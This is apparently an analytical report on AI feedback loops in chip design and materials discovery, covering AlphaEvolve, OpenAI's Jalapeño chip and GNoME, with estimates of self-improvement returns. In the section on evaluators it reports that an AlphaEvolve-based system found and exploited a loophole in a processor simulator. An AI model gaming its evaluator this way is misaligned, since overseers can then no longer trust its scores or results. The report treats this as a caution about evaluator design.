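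Kundojjala and colleagues write that chip factories work with EDA vendors for about two years before a new process enters production, and specify which programs customers must use for the final checks. A Chinese supplier without that early access starts late on every new process at TSMC or Samsung.

AI might help Chinese suppliers of chip-design software catch up, but probably not just by tuning the settings of their tools. Empyrean says AI agents have cut one design task from four weeks to one, according to PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026), which would shorten a two-year project by about 3%. Searching for better settings can improve the results of a decent placement program, but it cannot make up for a missing one. Igor Markov, a critic of AlphaChip, similarly told Tom's Hardware that AI that manages the whole design process can be very powerful if the underlying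 tools are already good, but adds nothing if they are worthless.

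## AlphaEvolve: a system that improves the computers and models it runs on

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, rewrites programs, whereas DSO.ai changes the settings of programs that engineers wrote. Google has used AlphaEvolve on data-centre software, on AI chips and on the code that trains Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on. This feedback loop is better documented than any other of its kind, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of its strength.

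### How the search works

The user supplies a working program and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluator, a second program that runs each new version and scores it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from a database of earlier versions, plus a few others as inspiration.
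2. It puts them into a prompt, along with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. A Gemini model writes a change to the parent program.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database, and the loop starts again.

High-scoring programs tend to become parents, but the database also keeps a variety of unusual ones so that the search doesn't get stuck. The 2025 system used a small, fast Gemini model for most suggestions and a larger one for occasional better ones. A run needs thousands of suggestions, whereas FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, needed millions. AlphaEvolve can therefore use a slow evaluator, even one that takes 100 hours of computing per program.

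One of its first products was a scheduling rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if half of its processors are idle, so those processors are stranded. The rule scores every machine that has room for a job. If the job would take a fraction *c* of the machine's free processors and a fraction *m* of its free memory, then

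score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and Borg favours machines with higher scores. The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal, and to more when they differ.

Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 8 processors and 16 GB free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 5 processors and 40 GB free, so *c* is 0.8, *m* is 0.2 and the score is −5.25. The job would leave machine A with exactly enough room for another job of the same kind, but it would leave machine B with 32 GB of memory and only one processor to use it.

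The rule is a few lines of ordinary code that engineers can read and debug, which is partly why Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a reinforcement-learning system.

### Why it needs a reliable evaluator

AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a program can grade the answers, which excludes most laboratory science. Language models often suggest code that doesn't work, and the evaluator has to reject it. The scheduling problem was unusually safe because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad rule would waste capacity but couldn't put a job on a machine where it doesn't fit.

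If the evaluator has a flaw, the search may well find it. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain et al., 2026) connected AlphaEvolve to a processor simulator, and the combined system found and exploited a loophole in the simulator. Some of its designs also broke the rules on memory use or could not have worked as real hardware, so the researchers checked the final candidates by hand.

Building a good evaluator can also take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions.

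Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* calls the system a "specialized AI coding agent". It is narrow in that it does only one kind of task, raising the score of a piece of code, although the code can deal with anything from warehouse routes to DNA sequencing. But its skill comes from a general model. In a test on matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve did worse when it could use only a small language model. A halt to progress in general models would also hold back AlphaEvolve, so it is a poor example of narrow AI as an alternative to general AI.

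### The gains announced in 2025

Google tested the scheduling rule in a simulator on recent workloads, then deployed it in all its data centres. Measurements after the rollout showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that it had been running for over a year by May 2025. This is stronger evidence than most claims about AI tools have, because Google compared the rule with the one it replaced and measured the result in production.

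The second gain came from a kernel, a small program that an AI chip runs over and over. This kernel multiplies matrices too big to fit in the chip's fastest memory, so it cuts them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size, scoring candidate rules by the kernel's running time on real TPUs. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's actual users, used half of them in the search, and tested the result on the other half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had written, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

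Those two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. A kernel that is 23% faster finishes in 19% less time, and 19% of 5% is about 1%. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast version would save only about another 4%.

(AlphaEvolve is better known for finding a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. The kernel speedup did not come from this discovery. It came from choosing better tile sizes.)

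The third gain was in hardware, where AlphaEvolve simplified the RTL of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit by removing unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. However, Novikov and colleagues report that synthesis tools used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

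AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a core kernel in most language models, 32% faster in one configuration. That configuration runs a finished model on GPUs, so the result does not speed up training Gemini on TPUs.

### Later results

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for optimizing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, said the system had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. That sounds like a bigger change than removing unneeded bits, but Google DeepMind gave no figures for the chip's power, performance or area.

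According to the same update, AlphaEvolve found better cache replacement policies in two days, where people had needed months. A cache is a small, fast memory inside a processor, and the policy decides which data to discard when it fills up. The claim matches work by Gupta and colleagues. On recorded workloads from Google's data centres, their best policy let a simulated processor complete 5.3% more instructions per clock cycle than the previous best policy. On an older and much more studied set of programs, the improvement was 0.9% and took 18 days to find.

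Those figures come from a simulator and concern general-purpose processors, not TPUs. Cache policies can also do badly on unfamiliar workloads. A separate system, *Agentic Architect* (2026), evolved a policy that beat the strongest existing one by about half a percent. Both policies did much worse on Google workloads that the search had not used.

In Spanner, Google's large database, AlphaEvolve cut write amplification by 20%. Write amplification is the ratio of the data the system physically writes to the data a user asked it to store. AlphaEvolve's ideas for compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, reduced the storage space that software takes up by nearly 9%.

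The compiler result most likely comes from *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), which used AlphaEvolve to write a rule for when a compiler should replace a function call with a copy of the function's code. Across more than ten of Google's programs, the rule made the compiled files 8.79% smaller on average. A neural network that Google already used for this decision made them 8.52% smaller, so the new rule shrank them by about a further 0.3%, though a short rule is also easier to maintain than a neural network.

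### Estimating the return per cycle

AlphaEvolve produces a faster kernel, which makes training cheaper. Cheaper training leads to a better Gemini, which in turn improves AlphaEvolve. This loop passes the deletion test, because without the faster kernel the next Gemini would have had slightly less training for the same money.

The usual measure for such gains is effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. If the scheduling and kernel gains both applied to Gemini's training, effective compute would rise by

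1.007 × (1 / 0.99) ≈ 1.017

or about 1.7%. This is generous, since the scheduling rule recovers ordinary processors and memory, and Gemini trains on TPUs. The circuit adds nothing if the synthesis tools would have made the same change.

An extra 1.7% is not much for a new model. If Google's effective training compute doubled every six months, it would grow by that much every four or five days anyway.

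To estimate the return per cycle, *k*, suppose that the next round of AlphaEvolve would have found another 1.7% even without the first gain. Suppose also that its results rise in full proportion to effective compute. With 1.7% more compute, it then finds 1.7% × 1.017 ≈ 1.729%. The first gain has added only 0.029 percentage points to the second, so

*k* = 0.029 / 1.7 ≈ 0.017

Under the formula *g*/(1 − *k*), a first gain of 1.7% grows to a total of 1.73%. *k* would reach 1 only if the extra 1.7% of compute doubled what AlphaEvolve finds in the next round.

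Because the first gain lasts, it would also help later rounds. Over ten more rounds of the same size, it would add about 0.3 percentage points, a sixth of the original gain. But later gains may well be smaller. Gupta and colleagues note that winning margins in cache design have been shrinking for years.

Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as "moderate" and say that each cycle of the loop takes months. That is faster than any loop that needs a new chip, but with such a low *k*, faster cycles would make little difference.

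### The case for a stronger loop

The estimate covers two early gains, and AlphaEvolve could find many more. Under the assumptions above, *k* grows with the total gain per round.

| Gains of 1.7% in each round | Total gain per round | *k* if results rise in proportion to compute | *k* if results rise with its square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 41 | 100% | 1 | 0.41 |

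AlphaEvolve would need 41 gains of this size in every round to reach the threshold, even on the more generous assumption. The new gains would also have to come from other parts of the system, because the kernel it has already improved can't be improved much further.

Google has not published a new total that includes the later results. In December 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) still gave the same 0.7% and 1%. Outside companies have reported much larger improvements. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes the payments company Klarna, which doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after trying nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. But Google's engineers had probably tuned Gemini's training code much more than Klarna had tuned its own, so there was less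 left to improve.

Earlier results can also help later searches directly, without saving compute. Chen and colleagues tried to make compiled programs faster as well as smaller. Starting from scratch, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped improving when its programs were still 2.4% slower than the standard compiler's. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did better but still had not beaten the standard compiler after about a week. It did so when the researchers started it from the older model's best rule. This is real feedback, because the later success depended on the earlier search, but it improved a compiler rather than AlphaEvolve itself.

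Novikov and colleagues suggest a more direct route, training the next Gemini on what AlphaEvolve has found. The model would then learn from the search itself, and *k* could be higher than any saving in compute would imply. They present this as a next step and do not report having tried it.

The engineers' time that AlphaEvolve saves may matter more than the compute. According to Novikov and colleagues, it cut the work of optimizing the kernel from several months to days (from weeks to days, according to Google DeepMind's announcement). If a company has 100 engineers doing such work, and AlphaEvolve takes over 40 tasks a year that would each have taken one engineer three months, it frees ten engineer-years. That is 10% of the team's time, compared with 1.7% of its compute. A later system for writing TPU kernels, described in *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), matches code that experts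 tuned by hand, which saves the experts' time but no compute.

How much the freed time speeds up research depends on what limits progress. If researchers are mostly waiting for computing power to run experiments, 10% more engineering time will speed them up by much less than 10%. Some of the freed time will go into writing evaluators.

Google DeepMind's leadership sees a stronger loop in its general AI agents. In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026) reports that agents now control part of the lab's computing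 budget and choose experiments for the next Gemini. The lab has not disclosed how much of the budget they control, and Kavukcuoglu says full recursive self-improvement is still far away. These agents do a much wider range of research work than AlphaEvolve, so even if their loop is strong, AlphaEvolve's *k* could be close to 0.02.

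## General language models taking over chip design: OpenAI's Jalapeño and other chips

AlphaEvolve uses a general language model as one part of a fixed search procedure. OpenAI used its general models more broadly on Jalapeño, its first chip, to rewrite circuits, shorten rounds of testing, and write software for the finished chip. OpenAI said in its June 2026 announcement that it offers these same models to its users.

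### What Jalapeño does well

OpenAI designed Jalapeño from scratch for running language models, whereas most rivals adapted older designs. Moving data causes much of the delay and energy use in running these models, so the chip keeps data close to the circuits that need it. For example, a model writing a reply stores intermediate results for all the text so far, and Jalapeño's software can control exactly where those results are stored. TechInsights, a firm that analyses chips, reports that TSMC makes Jalapeño on its 3-nanometre process.

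In August 2026 OpenAI published results from InferenceX, a public benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The table gives the peak number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that each chip processed per second on three openly available models. OpenAI reported the figures per kilowatt of rated chip power, so multiplying them by each chip's rating (0.7 kW for Jalapeño, 1.2 for Nvidia's GB200 and 1.4 for its GB300) gives the tokens per second per chip.

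| Model | Nvidia chip | Per kW: Jalapeño / Nvidia | Ratio | Per chip: Jalapeño / Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.9 | 59,800 / 54,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.7 | 13,700 / 16,500 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.5 | 12,700 / 16,600 |

Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt, but on the two larger models it does less work per chip than the GB300. It therefore suits a company that is short of electricity better than one that is short of chips. It also completes a request in about 28% to 57% of the time the Nvidia systems take.

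Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models answered a set of mathematics questions as well as they do on Nvidia chips. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and the test used single questions and answers rather than the long, many-step sessions that AI agents produce.

They also consider the comparison with the GB200 and GB300 somewhat unfair, because Jalapeño uses a newer type of memory. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, uses it too, and was already reaching customers in August. By their figures, a Vera Rubin system does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as a GB200 system. That figure comes from a different test, so it can't be compared directly with Jalapeño's 1.9, but it is a good reason to doubt that Jalapeño will have a large lead over other chips of its generation.

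### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out, which is compatible with the 16 months that Shan and colleagues count from the first hiring. Tape-out was in late 2025, so the nine months began around the start of that year, and the team presumably spent the months before that on recruitment and planning.

OpenAI also began using its models on the design in early 2025, so they were available for nearly all of the nine months. Press accounts disagree about which model it used first. 郑 (2026), in *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, names o3-mini, while 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026) names GPT-4o. Both are far weaker than OpenAI's current models.

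It is unclear how much of the time saved was due to AI. The June announcement credits the speed to close work between OpenAI's software and hardware engineers, Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon, and the use of models in "parts of the design and optimization process". Broadcom has done similar work on Google's TPUs for years, so OpenAI's new team did not have to learn it from scratch. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and a very good team.

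Isolating AI's contribution would require a comparison with a second team that had the same budget and the same help from Broadcom but no language models. Without that comparison, the nine-month result is impressive but has at least four plausible causes.

### How a model shrinks a circuit

The circuits are easier to judge because OpenAI could compare versions with and without a model's changes. It published these results on 18 November 2026. The fullest press account is *OpenAI、自社AIで半導体の回路設計を改良 AMDの主力GPU設計で最大14％向上* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

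The models worked on Jalapeño's matrix unit, which does the large multiplications central to a language model, and its vector unit, which does most of the other arithmetic. They tried different logic for the same calculation, shared hardware between operations, and changed how the work was divided between clock cycles.

An example adapted from 郑 shows why that division matters. Suppose a circuit multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the 16 products. If it adds them one after another, the signal passes through 15 adders in a row. If it adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, it still does 15 additions, but the signal passes through only four levels of adders.

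If the work takes two clock cycles, the circuit needs registers, which are small stores that hold intermediate results from one cycle to the next. The designer must decide where to put them.

| Position of the registers | Numbers to store | Bits in each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the multiplications | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| After the first level of addition | 8 | 17 | 136 |
| After the second level | 4 | 18 | 72 |
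| After the third level | 2 | 19 | 38 |

Later positions need fewer registers, which saves area and power, but more of the arithmetic has to finish within the first cycle. If all of it can finish in one cycle, the circuit needs no intermediate registers. A synthesis program is good at simplifying the logic between registers but has limited freedom to reorganise the calculation around them. An engineer or a language model can reorganise it by rewriting the RTL.

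One multiplier in Jalapeño became about 15% smaller and now finishes in one cycle instead of two. An adder also became about 15% smaller but still takes two cycles. OpenAI has not published the circuits, as 郑 notes, so outsiders cannot tell which changes produced the savings. The team estimates that the models' changes reduced standard-cell area by about 13% across the vector unit and 10% across the matrix unit.

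The multiplier and adder savings remain after synthesis, so synthesis tools evidently did not find these improvements independently, as they had found AlphaEvolve's improvement to a TPU circuit. OpenAI confirmed that the new circuits work in the manufactured chip, but the percentages are still estimates because nobody manufactured a Jalapeño with the old circuits.

Moving registers can easily break a circuit. Suppose one block passes results to another, and a register between them holds each result until the second block is ready. If a model removes that register, the circuit may still pass every test in which data flows without interruption, but lose a result the first time the second block pauses. To catch such errors, engineers use a program that compares the old and new circuits over every permitted sequence of inputs, including pauses and resets, although on a complicated circuit the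 program may run out of time before finishing.

### How much of the efficiency came from AI

Cutting 10% to 13% from the arithmetic units improves the whole chip by less than that, because standard cells exclude the large memory blocks and the chip uses much of its energy on memory and on moving data. If the two units use half of the chip's power, and their power use falls in line with their area, the chip uses about 6% less power for the same work. By this estimate, Jalapeño would have done about 1.4 to 1.8 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia chips even with the old circuits.

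OpenAI says the savings let the team fit more computing into the chip on schedule, so the team seems to have used at least some of the saved area for extra arithmetic. About 13% more arithmetic could fit in the same area. That would speed up reading prompts, but the speed of writing replies depends more on memory.

AI probably contributed more by writing kernels. Using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the team took two months to get three open models that weren't in the original plan running well on Jalapeño. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts.

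OpenAI warns that this speedup does not apply to the whole model. If the selected parts took half of the running time, a speedup of 1.65 would make the whole model about 25% faster. AI's software and circuit improvements would then together account for a factor of about 1.3 in work per watt, leaving a factor of 1.1 to 1.4 for the architecture, the newer memory and the manufacturing process. These shares are guesses, and they overstate AI's contribution because human experts would have improved their own kernels with more time. But the models probably contributed more through software, where a change takes effect in days, than through the circuits.

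OpenAI's engineers also made the kernel work easier for AI. They designed the chip so that a programmer can predict when data will arrive and which parts will wait for others. This helps people too, but an AI agent can use that predictability to try many more versions of a kernel.

### AMD's graphics processors

AMD's flagship GPU, which competes with Nvidia's, was a harder test than a company's first chip because engineers had already refined its design for years. OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL of important blocks, including circuits for control and data movement as well as arithmetic. They used Synopsys tools to check that each new version behaved like the old one and to measure its power, speed and area.

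OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area (PPA) over designs that AMD had already heavily optimised. It says the two companies made about a year's worth of progress in under five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent to the factory and added others to its files for future products. It also confirmed single-digit improvements in important blocks of its next flagship CPU.

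This baseline is much better than the default settings that many vendors compare against in their success stories. AMD's decision to manufacture the changes also matters, because a mistake in a flagship chip would be very expensive.

The 14% figure is much less informative. PPA covers power, performance and area, and OpenAI has not said which of these improved or how it combined them into one percentage. OpenAI also said "up to" 14%, so the other results were lower, and a block that improves by 14% may be a small part of the GPU. 日本時事新聞 found no separate announcement by AMD, and OpenAI did not name the products. The chips have not yet been manufactured, so there are no measurements from finished ones.

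AMD's GPUs can both train and run models, whereas Jalapeño was not designed for training. OpenAI's head of hardware, quoted by Axios, lists AMD among the company's suppliers of computing power. OpenAI's models are therefore improving chips that could help train their successors. Other AI developers can buy the same chips.

### Testing successive models on small processors

OpenAI also tested whether its newer models are better at chip design than its older ones. It used two small open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both follow RISC-V, a free standard for the instructions a processor understands.

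In the first task, a model received a core's RTL and had to make it complete more instructions per second. A simulator checked the result. A design that failed the check, or took up more than 16 times the original area, scored zero. OpenAI scored the others by multiplying instructions completed per clock cycle, measured on programs the model had not seen, by an estimate of the highest clock speed. It then scaled the scores so that the best was 1.

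GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both cores, using about 112,000 tokens per attempt. On PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's Sol series, GPT-6.1 Sol beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both cores.

The doubling could reflect, at least partly, fewer failed designs rather than faster processors. Failed designs score zero, so a model whose working designs score 0.6 averages 0.3 if half of its designs fail and 0.6 if none do. Fewer failures would be just as useful to a chip company, since each one uses up engineers' time and simulator time. Designs are also scored against the best attempt in the test, so the scores don't show how much faster they were than the original core.

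In the second task, the models received only a written specification and a template for connecting the core to its surroundings. They had to design how data would move through the processor. All five models scored higher on this task than on improving the existing RTL. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex.

It would be surprising if designing a processor from scratch were easier than improving one. OpenAI's partial explanation is that the new designs could leave out features of the original, such as performance counters and extra instructions, that contributed little to the score. PicoRV32 was also designed to be small rather than fast, and the test allowed 16 times its area, so a model had an obvious way to speed it up. The test also didn't check timing after placement and routing, when an apparent gain in clock speed can disappear.

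These weaknesses affect the models' scores more than their ranking, since every model took the same test. The 9,881 scored attempts are fairly good evidence that each generation of OpenAI's general models is better at chip design than the last.

### Other companies' attempts

Architect Labs says its Redwood chip was designed by AI, but there is less evidence for this claim than for Jalapeño. The company has tested the design on an FPGA, a ready-made chip whose logic can be rewired by loading a file. An FPGA test can show that the logic works, but not how fast the design would run, how much power it would draw or how large it would be if made as its own chip, because in the test all three depend on the FPGA's circuits.

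General models are also being used for macro placement, AlphaChip's task. *See it to Place it* presents VeoPlace, which uses a vision-language model, a model that takes in pictures as well as text, to guide a placement program. The model suggests roughly where components should go, much as an engineer does when looking at a floorplan, and the placement program still works out the positions.

Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence, which has trained a general-purpose language model, Ripple, for its chip-design platform. AlphaChip could only place macros, and its creators have evidently concluded that a chip-design company needs a more general model.

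Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* explains the company's reasoning. AI methods change faster than companies can build chips for them, so a chip may arrive after the models it was designed for are no longer used. If chip design were much faster, the chip and the model could be developed together, and each could improve the other. This account comes from a venture capital firm presenting founders who have a stake in the idea, so it describes what the founders hope to do.

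Ricursive also plans to train on synthetic data, which are examples it generates itself. Its founders worked on this technique for the language models Claude and Gemini. They want to keep each customer's designs separate and private, and they expect synthetic examples to be far more plentiful than real designs. If this works, an established chipmaker's archive of old designs would be less of an advantage. It would also weaken the loop in which each finished chip provides data that helps a tool design the next, because the tool could be trained without finished chips.

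### Which tasks have changed hands

"Taking over chip design" is accurate for some tasks and wrong for others.

| Task | What general models do | What still does the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and rewriting RTL | propose new circuits | simulators, synthesis programs |
| Checking a rewritten circuit | run the check, respond to failures | equivalence checkers |
| Choosing tool settings | suggest the next trial | the design tools themselves |
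| Macro placement | steer the search | placement programs |
| Standard cells and adders | little so far | NVCell, PrefixRL, synthesis programs |
| Writing kernels | write and tune the code | compilers, timing runs on the chip |

General models have mostly taken over work that engineers used to do by reading, judging and trying things out. Engineers still use older programs for proofs and large calculations. An equivalence checker that runs to completion can prove that two circuits behave alike, whereas a language model can only give an unproven answer. A placement program calculates positions for millions of cells faster and more cheaply than any language model could by writing them out one by one.

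A general model therefore makes good solvers more valuable, because they test whether its proposals work. The programs most at risk of being replaced are those that choose what the solvers should try next. DSO.ai does this with reinforcement learning, and ORFS-agent and CROP already do it with language models. The OpenAI results do not show which approach is better, because they compare the models' circuits with engineers' designs, not with the output of a specialised AI tool.

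Specialised AI does well where the same small problem keeps coming up and a program can score the answer. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes Nvidia using NVCell and PrefixRL alongside two large language models of its own. PrefixRL's 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than one from standard commercial tools. OpenAI's model achieved a smaller reduction of 15% on its adder, though the two started from different designs. There is no evidence that a general model is better than PrefixRL at designing adders, but PrefixRL can't rewrite a GPU's control logic.

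OpenAI and Synopsys are now training GPT-Synopsys, a "specialized AI model" meant to operate chip-design software as an experienced engineer would (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). It is supposed to run the tools, read their reports on timing, area and failed checks, and then produce a better circuit. 郑 expects its usefulness to depend on whether it can learn from those reports which ideas to abandon, because every hopeless design uses up costly verification and layout runs.

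GPT-Synopsys may be specialised without being narrow, because a GPT model with extra training in chip design would probably keep most of its general knowledge of language, programming and mathematics.

### A loop that runs through the general model

The weakest link in AlphaChip's loop was the one from better AI back to the design tool. That link is direct with Jalapeño, because the model that designs circuits and writes kernels is also the product OpenAI is already trying to improve. The RISC-V tests suggest that the model gets better at chip design as it improves overall.

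The return per cycle from computing power alone is still small. Suppose AI made Jalapeño 1.3 times as efficient, as in the generous estimate above, and the chip supplied a tenth of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI would then have about 2.4% more total computing power than without AI's help. If the models' results in the next round rose in full proportion to computing power, *k* would be about 0.024, not much above the 0.017 estimated for AlphaEvolve. The part of the gain that came from circuits would also take years to have any effect.

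A general model can do a larger share of the research than a narrow tool can. Under the assumptions used earlier for computer hardware, a loop reaches the threshold when the tool supplies a fifth of all research input. Even a perfect macro placer would supply only about 1%. If chip design makes up half of hardware research, a general model would have to do 40% of the design work to reach that threshold. In early 2025 OpenAI's models were adjusting adders and multipliers. By late 2026 they were rewriting control logic for AMD and designing small processors from a page of requirements. They are still a long way from 40%, and factories, materials and test wafers set their own limits, but a general model is not confined to one step of the work, whereas AlphaChip was designed only for placement.

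This also changes what a policy of keeping AI narrow could achieve. A regulator could once have allowed chip-design AI while restricting general AI, because they were different programs. If the best chip designer is a general model, allowing companies to use it means allowing them to use general AI. A company that stayed with narrow tools would keep the placement programs, the equivalence checkers and systems such as PrefixRL, which are still excellent at their own tasks. But it would need human engineers to write most of the RTL again, and it would lose whatever advantage AMD gained by making a year's progress in five months.

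## AI materials discovery: GNoME, A-Lab and their critics

A chip designer, human or AI, has to work with materials that the factory can already use. A better insulator or conductor could improve every chip that contains it. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration), a narrow AI system that searches for new crystals. It has a strong feedback loop, but the loop runs entirely on computers.

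### What GNoME predicts

GNoME's neural network takes a description of a crystal and predicts its energy. Atoms tend to settle into low-energy arrangements, so the energy is a guide to whether the crystal could exist.

Chemists work with the formation energy, which is the energy of the crystal minus the energy of the same atoms as pure elements, divided by the number of atoms. A negative value means that the elements release energy when they combine. The crystal can still be unstable, because the same atoms might release even more energy by forming something else.

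Suppose two elements, A and B, have one known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A search then finds a crystal of A₂B at −0.28 eV per atom. The same three atoms could instead form one unit of AB and a leftover atom of A, with an average of −0.27. A₂B has slightly lower energy, so it is stable. Next, the search finds A₃B.

| Crystal | Formation energy | Best competing mixture | Energy of the mixture | Stable? |
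|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₂B, before the discovery of A₃B | −0.28 | A + AB | −0.27 | yes |
| A₃B | −0.25 | A + A₂B | −0.21 | yes |
| A₂B, after the discovery of A₃B | −0.28 | A₃B + AB | −0.30 | no |

On a graph of formation energy against the proportion of B, the stable crystals are the corners of the convex hull, the line a string would follow if pulled tight underneath all the points. A crystal above the hull can lower its energy by turning into its neighbours on the hull, though some, like diamond, last almost indefinitely. The hull includes only crystals that somebody has thought of, so a newly discovered crystal can push an older one off it, as A₃B did to A₂B.

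### The loop inside the computer

Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, started with about 69,000 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated energies. They then ran six rounds of active learning, a method in which a model helps to choose the data it will learn from next. Each round had four steps:

1. A program altered known crystals to make new candidates, for instance by replacing some of the atoms of one element with another. It made more than a billion over the whole project.
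2. The network predicted the candidates' energies and discarded those that looked unstable.
3. Density functional theory (DFT), a way of calculating energies from quantum mechanics, checked the rest.
4. The DFT results trained a better network, and the stable crystals became starting points for new candidates.

The network saves a lot of computing. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) estimates that DFT takes about 100 processor-hours per crystal, so checking a billion candidates would take 100 billion processor-hours.

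The hit rate, the share of checked candidates that DFT found to be stable, rose from under 6% to over 80%. For a second kind of network, which takes only a chemical formula as input, it rose from under 3% to 33%. The main network's average error fell from 0.021 to 0.011 eV per atom. That is about as large as A₂B's margin of stability in the example, so the candidates still needed the DFT check. For comparison, *Novel inorganic crystal structures predicted using autonomous simulation agents* (Ye, Lei and colleagues, 2022) reports 96,640 crystals calculated with an earlier active-learning system, of which fewer than 1% were on the hull or within 0.001 eV of it.

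GNoME easily passes the deletion test, because without the early rounds the later networks would have had less data to learn from and fewer crystals to alter. The number of stable crystals found per 100 DFT calculations rose from about 6 at the start to 80 at the end. A perfect network could only raise that to 100, so most of the possible gain in hit rate has already happened.

The loop takes in new data only from DFT calculations, not laboratory experiments, so more rounds make the network better at predicting what DFT will calculate, including DFT's mistakes. The calculations also treat a crystal as if it were at absolute zero, while chemists usually make crystals in hot furnaces. Merchant and colleagues say the open problems include the effects of heat and disorder, and whether anyone can make the crystals.

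### What Google DeepMind claimed

GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Many of them were unstable compared with other new crystals, which left 381,000 new crystals on the final hull. Earlier work had found about 48,000 stable crystals, so Merchant and colleagues called this an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

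"Scaling deep learning for materials discovery" also reported that 736 of GNoME's crystals matched ones that other researchers had made independently. This is good evidence that some of the predictions are right, but it doesn't show what fraction are, because nobody has tried to make most of the 381,000 new crystals that GNoME predicted to be stable.

### Novelty, credibility and utility

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) proposed that a predicted material should be new, possible to make, and useful. They found "scant evidence" of GNoME crystals that met all three conditions.

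The critics' main objection is that GNoME's predictions don't account for disorder, in which different elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. This happens when potassium replaces some of the sodium in table salt. DFT can't put half an atom of each metal in one position, so it has to assume a definite pattern. One GNoME crystal, TbSmSeO₂, has terbium and samarium in separate positions. The two metals have the same charge and nearly the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix, giving the same structure as the known compound La₂SeO₂.

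A pattern like this usually makes a crystal less symmetrical, and the effect is visible across GNoME's whole database. Its four most common symmetry types all lack a centre of symmetry and cover about a third of the crystals. Among the 24 most common types in the main database of real inorganic crystals, only one lacks a centre of symmetry, and it covers about 1% of the crystals.

GNoME's list also includes 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium and protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in minute quantities. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 compounds contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The two groups together make up about 11% of the list.

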